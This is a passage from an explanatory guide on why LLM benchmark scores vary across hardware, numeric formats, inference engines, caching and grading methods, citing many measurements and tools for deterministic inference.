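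For Llama-3.1-8B on a maths benchmark, p was 0.48%, which gives a 62% chance of a difference within 200 tokens and a 99% chance within 1,000. The formula simplifies by assuming that steps are independent, and when Cooper and colleagues used it with their own estimates of p, the prediction was typically about one and a half times the measured rate. The formula still explains why reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens, are especially hard to repeat exactly.

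Counting how many outputs change can greatly exaggerate how unstable a score is, because different outputs can get the same result. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of its programs were identical in BF16 and FP16. But the two versions both passed or both failed on 97.6% of the tasks.

### Ways to make the replies repeatable

An evaluator could keep the batch size constant by processing one request at a time. This works but is very slow, because GPUs are efficient only when they handle many requests together. Researchers have developed several faster methods.

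The best-known method uses batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman prompt. The kernels are slower because they can't always divide the work in the way that is fastest for a given batch size. In a test with Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

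SGLang's developers built on these kernels to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode was about 34% slower on average with two of the three attention kernels it tested. In one test of 50 trials, the same prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

The slowdown can be greater on a shared server, because every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once on SGLang and generated 931 tokens per second. When the result of one request had to be repeatable, the total speed fell to 415 tokens per second. This matters less for a benchmark run in which every result has to be repeatable. For large jobs of that kind, they measured a slowdown of 24% to 36%.

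A second approach is to calculate in FP32, which makes flips rare even though the order of addition can still vary. According to Yuan and colleagues, this takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. They therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

They tested these options on 500 maths problems with a reasoning model, changing the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. Over 90% of the problems had at least one different reply in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32 and under 3.4% with LayerCast. However, LayerCast took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as ordinary BF16 when Chu and colleagues tested it on another GPU.

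A third approach keeps the fast kernels and checks the tokens they produce. Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which generates a group of tokens in the normal way, then recalculates them in a pass of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. It accepts the tokens if they match. Otherwise, it discards everything from the first mismatch onward and continues with the recalculated token. In the test with 11 requests, only one had to be repeatable, and LLM-42 still generated 911 tokens per second because it didn't have to check the other ten.

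Chu and colleagues reduced the checking further with MarginGate, which recalculates a step only if the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. They raised the threshold until every reply in their test set matched the reference. At that threshold, MarginGate checked 18.6% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for LLM-42.

MarginGate works less well for models with many near-ties. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it checked almost half the steps and added 85% to the running time, compared with 72% for LLM-42, which checks every token. MarginGate's threshold also offers weaker assurance than a fixed order of addition. A lower threshold for Llama-3.1-8B left 1.7% of replies different, so a threshold that works on one set of prompts could miss a rare large shift on another.

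All these methods can still give different answers on different types of GPU. Different GPUs may use different kernels, and their specialised matrix units don't all round in the same way. A batch-invariant kernel can give one repeatable answer on an A100 and another on an H100. LayerCast reduces these differences, but the order of addition can still vary between GPUs.

Cooper and colleagues addressed this with ReproFuse. It uses only standard 32-bit arithmetic, which gives the same result on every GPU that follows the standard, and fixes the order of addition for each matrix size. In their tests, the matrix multiplications in the model's main layers gave results that were identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

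They then compared complete greedy replies across the three GPUs. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems got different replies on at least two GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the highest figure was 0.51%. With ReproFuse, only one problem in total got different replies across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers traced that difference to the attention calculation, which ReproFuse doesn't control. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

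### Current support in vLLM and SGLang

Evaluators don't need to write their own kernels to use batch invariance. As of late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that takes one setting to switch on. The developers still label it a beta and warn that it may reduce performance. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onward and on some AMD and Intel hardware, whereas an earlier version required newer NVIDIA chips such as the H100. Tested models include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and gpt-oss. The mode doesn't yet support certain unusual layer sizes when a model is spread over several GPUs, but none of the tested models has one.

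SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that works with several attention kernels and with temperatures above zero. Above zero, the engine combines the batch-invariant calculation with a fixed seed so it can repeat the same random draws. The seed defaults to 42, so, as with vLLM's default, a team has to change it between runs to measure re-run noise.

Both engines' modes need testing on the hardware that will run the evaluation. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that generated text in two ways and required identical results. The test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs even with batch invariance on, but passed on other hardware. SGLang includes a test that repeats prompts under different conditions and counts the distinct outputs; the count should always be one. An evaluator can do the same with a few benchmark questions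 by running them alone, in small batches and in large batches.

Even with deterministic arithmetic, a checkpoint can give different answers if its input changes. The chat template for Llama 3.2 normally writes the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs continued past midnight, the new date alone could change the replies to up to 37.6% of prompts. This looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant. Saving the complete prompt, including the template's additions, makes this kind of error easy to find.

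### A repeatable difference between checkpoints may still be luck

Exact repeatability is useful for debugging. If a team changes the harness and the model's replies stay identical, any change in the score must come from the harness. If a reply changes, the team can find the first token that differs and look for the cause. Without repeatability, the team would have to separate the effect of its change from random changes in the replies. Repeatability also matters for audits in fields such as finance and healthcare, where an investigator may need to reproduce exactly what a model wrote.

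Determinism is less useful for comparing checkpoints. If the old checkpoint scores 70% and the new one scores 72%, determinism ensures that they get those same scores in every greedy run. The gap then comes from the weights, since nothing else has changed, but that doesn't establish that the new weights are better.

Even a small change in the weights moves the logits and can resolve many near-ties differently. Suppose two checkpoints are equally capable, and on 20 of the 200 questions each reaches a near-tie early in its reply. One option leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, and each checkpoint is equally likely to take either. If the questions are independent, the new checkpoint has about a 13% chance of getting at least four more right than the old one, a gain of at least two points with no difference in ability. Deterministic inference would reproduce this gain in every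 re-run because it would resolve each near-tie the same way each time.

A repeatable reply can still depend on an arbitrary choice of number format. Du and colleagues used settings that made repeated runs identical to the last bit within each format, then ran the same weights and prompts in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. Between 49% and 100% of the replies differed between the two formats, depending on the model and benchmark. When Qwen2.5-3B answered the maths questions in GSM8K, 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

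On a 200-question benchmark, 19% would be 38 questions. If each was as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, the score would typically shift by about six questions, or three percentage points. The changes can also nearly cancel out in the total score. In both cases, each format gives the same results every time, so rerunning them can't show which format better represents the checkpoint's ability.

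Higher precision reduces this problem but does not remove it. Cooper and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B with LayerCast and ReproFuse, which both use FP32 arithmetic and both gave identical replies in repeated runs on the same GPU. The two methods differ mainly in the order of addition, yet their scores differed by one or two problems per benchmark. A team using only one method would see no re-run noise and might not realise that the other would give a slightly different score.

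A deterministic identity control therefore can't measure how sensitive a score is to small numerical changes. The gaps between logits give some indication of this sensitivity. Fu and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may be able to estimate the effect of rounding from the token probabilities in a single run. If the top two tokens are often nearly tied, small numerical changes could alter many replies. But a near-tie between two words with the same meaning may not affect the answer, so this method can't predict the change in the score on its own.

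The number of near-ties also varies between checkpoints. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced flips by 22%, probably because it made the model more confident about text like the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model to keep its top two logits further apart. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced flips by 35% but did not eliminate them, and it lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 2.9 points. A new checkpoint can therefore be more stable than the old one without being more accurate.

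In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against relying on deterministic evaluation. They accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. But for judging a model, they consider it more important that the distribution of outputs is stable, meaning that each answer appears about as often in one set of runs as in another. They argue that many users only need the meaning to stay the same. They also report that single deterministic runs can miss abilities that appear in some sampled replies, as well as rare but dangerous outputs.

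These objections apply mainly to judging a model by one greedy reply per question, and less to batch-invariant kernels, because those also work with sampling. A team can run the benchmark five times at the temperature its users will get, with batch invariance on and a different recorded seed for each run. The five scores will show how much the model's answers vary, and the team can still reproduce any reply on the same hardware and software.

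## How far do scores move when only the hardware or inference software changes?

A team can't use a count of changed replies to predict how far its benchmark score will move. Researchers have measured the movement directly by running the same weights on different GPUs, on different inference engines, and with one part of an engine replaced. Most scores changed by no more than a few points. The largest changes could easily be mistaken for a real improvement, and some of them came from settings that an evaluator can correct.

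### Twelve hardware set-ups

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on vLLM under 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They used greedy decoding, so a fully repeatable system would have given each model the same score on a benchmark in all 12 configurations. Two of the models, called R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B here, are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and they could write up to 32,768 tokens per reply. The other two are ordinary chat models, limited to 2,048 tokens.

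The benchmarks included AIME'24, which has 30 competition maths problems, and MATH500, which has 500 maths problems. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
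| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Across the six A100 configurations, R1-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, so its accuracy ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. The lowest BF16 score came from two GPUs with a batch size of 32, and the highest from four GPUs with a batch size of 16. A team that tested its old checkpoint on the first set-up and its new one on the second could report a gain of almost 17 points even if the two checkpoints had identical weights.

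Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size affected the spread of scores, so a team can't apply a standard correction for, say, moving from two GPUs to four. FP16 usually gave a smaller spread than BF16, but for R1-Llama-8B on AIME'24 the standard deviation rose from 4.60 with BF16 to 6.00 with FP16.

### Small tests and long replies

One answer on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH500. Random changes also cancel out less completely on a small test. Suppose moving to another set-up changes the mark on a fraction f of n questions, and each change is independent and equally likely to help or harm. The typical change in the score is then

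√(f / n)

If 10% of the marks change, the score typically moves by 5.8 points on 30 questions but only 1.4 points on 500.

By this formula, the spread on AIME'24 would be about four times the spread on MATH500 if individual answers were equally unstable on both. The measured ratio for R1-Qwen-7B was almost nine, so its individual answers must also have been less stable on AIME'24, probably because the problems are harder. The model solved about 87% of the MATH500 problems but fewer than half of the AIME'24 problems. It can probably solve many MATH500 problems by more than one route, while it may be able to solve some AIME'24 problems only if its reasoning starts well.

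Long replies make the problem worse because an early difference affects more text. In BF16, the 12 replies of R1-Qwen-7B to an AIME problem matched for only about 46 tokens on average, so nearly all of the reasoning came after the first difference. For a given problem, the standard deviation of reply length across configurations averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cross-GPU test by Cooper and colleagues showed a similar contrast on GPQA-Diamond, where replies differed on 31% of the questions for Llama-3.2-3B and on all of them for a reasoning model.

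Greedy decoding can also cause a reasoning model to get stuck in a loop. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B reached the 16,000-token limit on 16 of 20 programming problems, and on 11 of them it was repeating a single sentence. If a changed token can determine whether a reply loops, it can also determine whether the reply contains an answer.

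The AIME figures exaggerate how much more the reasoning models' scores vary than the chat models'. The two chat models averaged only about 11% and 4% on AIME'24 when Yuan and colleagues sampled their replies. A model that fails almost every problem has few correct answers to lose, so its score can't fall much. On MATH500, where all four models' scores could vary more, the reasoning models' standard deviations were only slightly larger than the chat models'.

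Averaging sampled runs reduced the spread considerably. At a temperature of 0.7, R1-Qwen-7B's BF16 average across the six A100 set-ups ranged from 53.1% to 56.9% over 16 runs and from 54.2% to 55.2% over 64 runs. The FP32 averages over 64 runs varied slightly more than the BF16 ones. All six greedy BF16 scores were below the lowest 64-run average, as was the perfectly repeatable FP32 greedy score of 43.3%.

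### Six ways to run the same model

The choice of inference engine can matter more than the choice of GPU. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama against a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They tested five models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding and 16-bit weights on one H100 GPU. They processed one request at a time to rule out batching effects, applied each model's chat template themselves, and repeated every configuration with 12 seeds.

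R1-Qwen-7B had the largest spread:

| Engine | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 33.33% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 33.84% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 31.31% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 31.82% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 35.86% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 27.27% |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.60 points | 8.59 points |

Most spreads were much smaller. Of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, 17 had a spread below six points, and the median was 3.3. On GSM8K, the three Qwen3 models each varied by less than 0.4 points.

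For R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, each engine's accuracy was identical across all 12 seeds, but Ollama scored more than 16 points below vLLM. An identity control on one engine would have shown no re-run noise and missed this gap, because the engine's effect is a constant error that appears only when the engine changes. Ollama's deficit persisted on another type of GPU and at a temperature of 0.7.

The rankings were more stable than the scores. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with transformers. Pape and colleagues consider this unsurprising because most of the models' scores were far apart. The exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3 4B beat R1-Qwen-7B by 71 correct answers to 66 with transformers but lost by 70 to 71 with LMDeploy. Successive checkpoints of one model often score as close together as these two models, so the 19 stable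 rankings are weak evidence that a ranking of checkpoints would hold.

### Defaults that an evaluator can correct

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two default behaviours. First, Ollama added a beginning-of-text token to prompts even when the researchers had prepared the full prompt and asked the engine to leave it unchanged. LMDeploy did the same for R1-Qwen-7B. Second, Ollama applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which can damage step-by-step maths reasoning because such reasoning has to repeat numbers and phrases.

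Removing the extra token raised LMDeploy's GSM8K score for R1-Qwen-7B from 73.5% to 78.2%. After this correction, every engine except Ollama scored between 78.2% and 78.5%, a difference of about three questions out of 1,319. In separate tests on Ollama, removing the token raised the score to 69.2%, and switching off the penalty raised it to 73.5%.

The same defaults had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use the special token. The model scored 90.8% on GSM8K with both transformers and Ollama. Running two checkpoints on the same engine therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Llama 3.1 8B beat R1-Qwen-7B by 5.8 points on transformers and by 12.4 points on Ollama, because Ollama's defaults hurt R1-Qwen-7B more. Checkpoints from a single training run usually share a template, but they can still differ in how repetitive their output is.

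Software that only passes prompts to an engine can also change results. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on six benchmarks with five frameworks. One framework, LangChain, ran the same weights on the same engine as the reference and differed only in how it handled the prompt. Under greedy decoding, it still moved Llama-3.2-1B's results by an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale.

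Their comparison with vLLM shows how easily a difference in settings can be mistaken for a numerical effect. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B scored almost exactly the same on vLLM as on the reference engine, but Qwen2.5-1.5B differed by 2.5 points on average. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels. However, the default settings they list include a repetition penalty for the Qwen model of 1.1 on the reference engine and 1.0 on vLLM, while the other two models have 1.0 on both. The greedy settings they list don't include this penalty, so the two engines may have applied different penalties. When they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere and sampled the replies, the Qwen model's average difference across all engines on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7.

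An evaluator can find such problems by comparing the exact tokens that reach the model and all the settings on each engine, including defaults. Published scores rarely come with this much detail. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models but released no code, and only 36% named the engine. A team that wants to compare its new checkpoint with a published score should therefore rerun the older model on the same software it uses for the new one.

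### Numerical differences that remain

After aligning prompts and settings, Pape and colleagues still found differences due to rounding, with no consistent direction. Switching off prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text, raised R1-Qwen-7B's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points on llama.cpp. Switching off CUDA graphs, a way of launching many GPU operations at once, often left GPQA-Diamond scores unchanged and moved them by at most 1.5 points.

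The reversed ranking on LMDeploy seems to have come from tied logits. The transformers library breaks ties by vocabulary order, while LMDeploy could pick either token. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to use the transformers rule, R1-Qwen-7B dropped from 71 correct answers to 64 and Qwen3 4B from 70 to 69, which put Qwen3 4B back in the lead.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* describes a similar pattern on a 40-problem programming test. Engines running the same model differed by a few problems in either direction, and their replies diverged only where the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied. Each problem was worth 2.5 points, so a difference of a few problems changed the score considerably.

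A team can't correct these differences the way it can correct a default, but it can measure them by running the old checkpoint on both set-ups. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards evaluate models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine where possible, and report the difference.

Safety scores can shift as well. JailbreakBench tests whether adversarial prompts can make a model comply with harmful requests. Attacks on R1-Qwen-7B succeeded about 52% of the time on vLLM, and the rate varied by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the attacks on every engine. The researchers looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, so either the defaults or numerical drift could explain the jailbreak result. A developer who saw the attack success rate fall by nine points after safety training would have to rule out a change of engine before crediting the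 training.

### Replacing the attention backend

Verma kept vLLM as the engine and changed only its attention backend, the code a model uses to relate each token to the ones before it. FlashAttention and FlashInfer are two backends that perform the same mathematical operation with different kernels.

Verma gave Qwen3-8B 256 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding. Changing the backend altered 55% of the replies at a 512-token limit and 52% at a 256-token limit. At the 256-token limit, it also altered 39% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 43% of those from Mistral-7B. As a control, Verma repeated the Qwen3-8B test five times without changing the backend, and under 1% of the replies differed, which makes it clear that the backend caused the larger differences.

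Its effect on the score is less clear. At the 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma doesn't treat this as evidence that FlashInfer is better, because it comes from one comparison on one set of questions. The two averages also don't show whether only six answers changed, all from wrong to right, or whether, for example, 16 improved and ten got worse.

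### Four possible outcomes for each question

To answer that, an evaluator has to match the results question by question, which gives four possible outcomes for each question. The counts below are from an invented example in which the old checkpoint answers the same 200 questions on two engines.

| First engine | Second engine | Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Still right | 130 |
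| Right | Wrong | Became wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Became right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | 50 |

The checkpoint scores 70% on both engines, although the marks changed on 20 questions. Two formulas separate the change in the score from the amount of change underneath it:

net change = (became right − became wrong) / n

share of marks changed = (became right + became wrong) / n

Here the net change is zero and the share of marks changed is 10%.

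Verma applied this method to prefix caching. Prompts in a benchmark often begin with the same instructions and worked examples, so caching can save a lot of time. In one test, with about 3,000 shared tokens and 40 queries, caching made each query more than five times as fast. To measure the effect on accuracy, Verma ran five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions on three models with caching off and then on.

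| Model | Replies with changed text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

For Qwen3-8B, about 469 of the 1,000 replies changed, but only 29 got a different mark. The net changes were small compared with the variation between the five sets of questions, so there is no sign that caching made any model less accurate. GSM8K is fairly easy for these models, though, and on a harder test, different reasoning might change the result more often.

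Caching can also disturb an identity control. A team that runs a benchmark twice on the same server may start the first run with an empty cache and the second with a full one. The team should either restart the server between runs or switch caching off, and record which it did.

In other kinds of model too, the average can stay the same while individual marks change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, studied LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing it strictly left to right. When they changed the GPU, LLaDA's accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, stayed at 73.5%, but 0.6% of the marks changed. The model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the mark unchanged. On one science question whose correct option was A, it chose D with 8-bit numbers and C with either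 16-bit format.

Even a change to the model's weights, such as compression, can leave average accuracy unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in half of those 145, more than 7% of answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. According to the paper, however, an exact balance is easier to reach by chance on such a small test.

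*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes "flips" and argues that they are a warning sign. Compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than their originals in a test of multi-turn conversation, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar. This reasoning doesn't apply to a change of engine or GPU. If the weights, prompt and settings are identical, flips only measure how many answers depend on small numerical differences.

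A team can use those flips as a baseline for judging a new checkpoint. Suppose moving the old checkpoint to another GPU changes the marks on 3% of the questions. If the new checkpoint's marks also differ from the old one's on 3% of the questions, numerical differences alone could explain that much change, even if slightly more marks went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If they differ on 15%, the training has probably changed the model's behaviour, and the balance between gains and losses will indicate whether it improved.

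## How much of the variation comes from grading?

When two runs of a benchmark give different scores, the model may have written different answers, or the grader may have marked the same answers differently. To isolate the grading, an evaluator saves the responses from one run and grades them again. Since the responses are the same, any change in the score must come from the grader.

Regrading also takes little time. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models give in when a user pushes back, generating the conversations took hours and grading them took minutes. The researchers had to regrade after noticing impossible totals. Their judge model labelled answers with words such as "CORRECT" and "INCORRECT", and the code that read the labels searched for "CORRECT" first. Because "INCORRECT" contains that word, the code counted every incorrect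 answer as correct. Repeating the grading with the same code would have given the same wrong totals. The researchers caught the bug because they had read some of the conversations and knew that the model had given wrong answers. They then corrected the code and regraded the saved conversations.

### Three ways to extract the same answers

Verma saved Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 maths problems in GSM8K and scored them with three extraction rules.

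| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy | What Verma observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% | Found some final answers that the marker rule missed |
| The number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% | Missed final answers that were not next to the marker |
| A number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% | Sometimes took a number from the middle of the working |

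The last-number rule did best here, but it would extract 7 instead of 18 from a reply that ended with "so she earns $18 in 7 days".

Each rule always gives the same answer the same score, so an identity control would show no grading noise with any of them. But scores differ between rules. The loose phrase rule marked 472 fewer answers correct than the last-number rule, and even the two better rules differed by 2.5 points, which is more than the gain in the toy example.

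The name of a grading rule isn't enough to reproduce a score. In the separate token-limit test, Verma reported a "strict accuracy" of 92.04% for the same model, benchmark and 512-token limit, about four points above the marker rule's result here. The exact rule or something else in the set-up must have differed.

A poor grading rule can distort a comparison if training has changed how the model formats its answers. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the user SandInTheDunes noticed a large gap between the maths scores of a base model and its instruction-trained version. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user passed on a report that the trained model's answers were right but the grader had counted them as invalid. The maintainers replied that the model didn't follow the format of the worked examples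 in the prompt, and that Llama 3.1's instruction-trained models had the same problem. Anyone who trusted the score could have concluded that the training had made the model worse at maths.

*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes how the company later replaced the grader with a new checker for mathematical answers and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. Verma recommends a checker that accepts equivalent forms of an answer, but only after testing it on hand-labelled replies. The sample should include awkward cases, such as replies with units or several candidate answers. A strict rule still makes sense for measuring whether the model follows a required format.

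### Generated answers and token probabilities

A harness can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write an answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the most likely letter as the model's choice. This method is more lenient when the model's most likely next token is an unrelated word. A written answer would then be wrong, but the model still gets the point if the correct letter is more likely than the other three.

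Saved text doesn't include these probabilities, so switching between the two methods usually requires running the model again. The prompt often changes as well. Verma tested the same Qwen3-14B weights in four set-ups on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Scoring method | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Chat template, no worked examples | 77.2% |
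| Written answer | Chat template, five worked examples | 75.2% |
| Probabilities of the options | Plain text, five worked examples | 75.8% |
| Letter probabilities at the first position of the reply | Chat template | 21.1% |

The top three results are within two points of each other. The 21.1% result is below the 25% that random guessing would give because the harness looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, and with the chat template the model didn't reliably put it there.

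The size of this error depends on the model. The gap between the written-answer method and the mismatched one was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A score below chance is an obvious warning, but a team could easily mistake a 1.6-point loss for a slightly weaker checkpoint. Verma suggests checking a small sample by hand whenever a new model family is added.

The order of the worked examples can also change the score. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its MMLU accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same example order as well as the same method.

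### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below their published MMLU results. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between the programs used to run the test. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU. Hugging Face also tested a third version, from Stanford's HELM project.

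The three programs used slightly different prompts, but they differed mainly in scoring. Berkeley's code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the model to produce the correct letter as its next token. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
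| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's version ranked Falcon-40B first, while the other two ranked it behind both of these LLaMA models. It also lowered LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about seven, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another. As Hugging Face pointed out, a developer who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have compared 48.8% with the published score and concluded that the training had failed.

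Contributors to EleutherAI's harness then rewrote its MMLU test to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. Hugging Face eventually evaluated more than 11,000 models for the leaderboard, which it now lists as archived.

Harnesses have since made such changes easier to trace. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, has *Task Versioning* rules that require every task to have a version such as 1-C. The number goes up when new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently. According to its documentation, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness now offers published prompts, versioning and shareable configuration files. Researchers can also cite an exact archived release of the harness, such as version 0.4.12 from May 2026 (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*).

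Versioning leaves some ambiguity because the current EleutherAI harness lets users switch a task from multiple choice to written answers when they start a run. A record therefore has to include the chosen format. If the version number has changed, the team still has to score the old checkpoint again.

### Model graders can change their verdicts

An extraction rule gives the same mark to the same text every time, even if the mark is wrong. A judge model generates its verdict token by token, so sampling and rounding can change the verdict as they can any other reply.

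*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how consistently judge models grade the same answer at temperature zero. Ayyagari saved ten models' answers to open-ended prompts and had four judge models grade them ten times. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. The table shows how often two gradings of the same answer disagreed.

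| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | No complete run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, which were probably close calls, two gradings of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. The true rates of disagreement may be higher, because the cloud service may have returned some stored verdicts instead of generating new ones.

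The effect on the final scores was much smaller, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If 5.29% of verdicts change on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the √(f / n) formula gives a typical change in the win rate of about 0.8 points, or slightly less if some of the changes involve ties. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten gradings, but two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less stable judge. On Arena-Hard, at least half of all pairs of its gradings differed in their top three.

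More grading would not have settled most of the close rankings. On Arena-Hard with Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Averaging out the judge's changes of verdict left the count at six, because 500 prompts were too few to distinguish such similar models.

Disagreement is more common when the answers are close in quality and the judge runs at a higher temperature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for one position.

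Yagubyan's percentage isn't directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time, 20% of verdicts go against the majority, but two randomly chosen verdicts disagree 32% of the time.

### Clear criteria make grading steadier

Judges are more consistent when they have a correct answer to compare against. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. The remainder came from judges disagreeing about particular answers.

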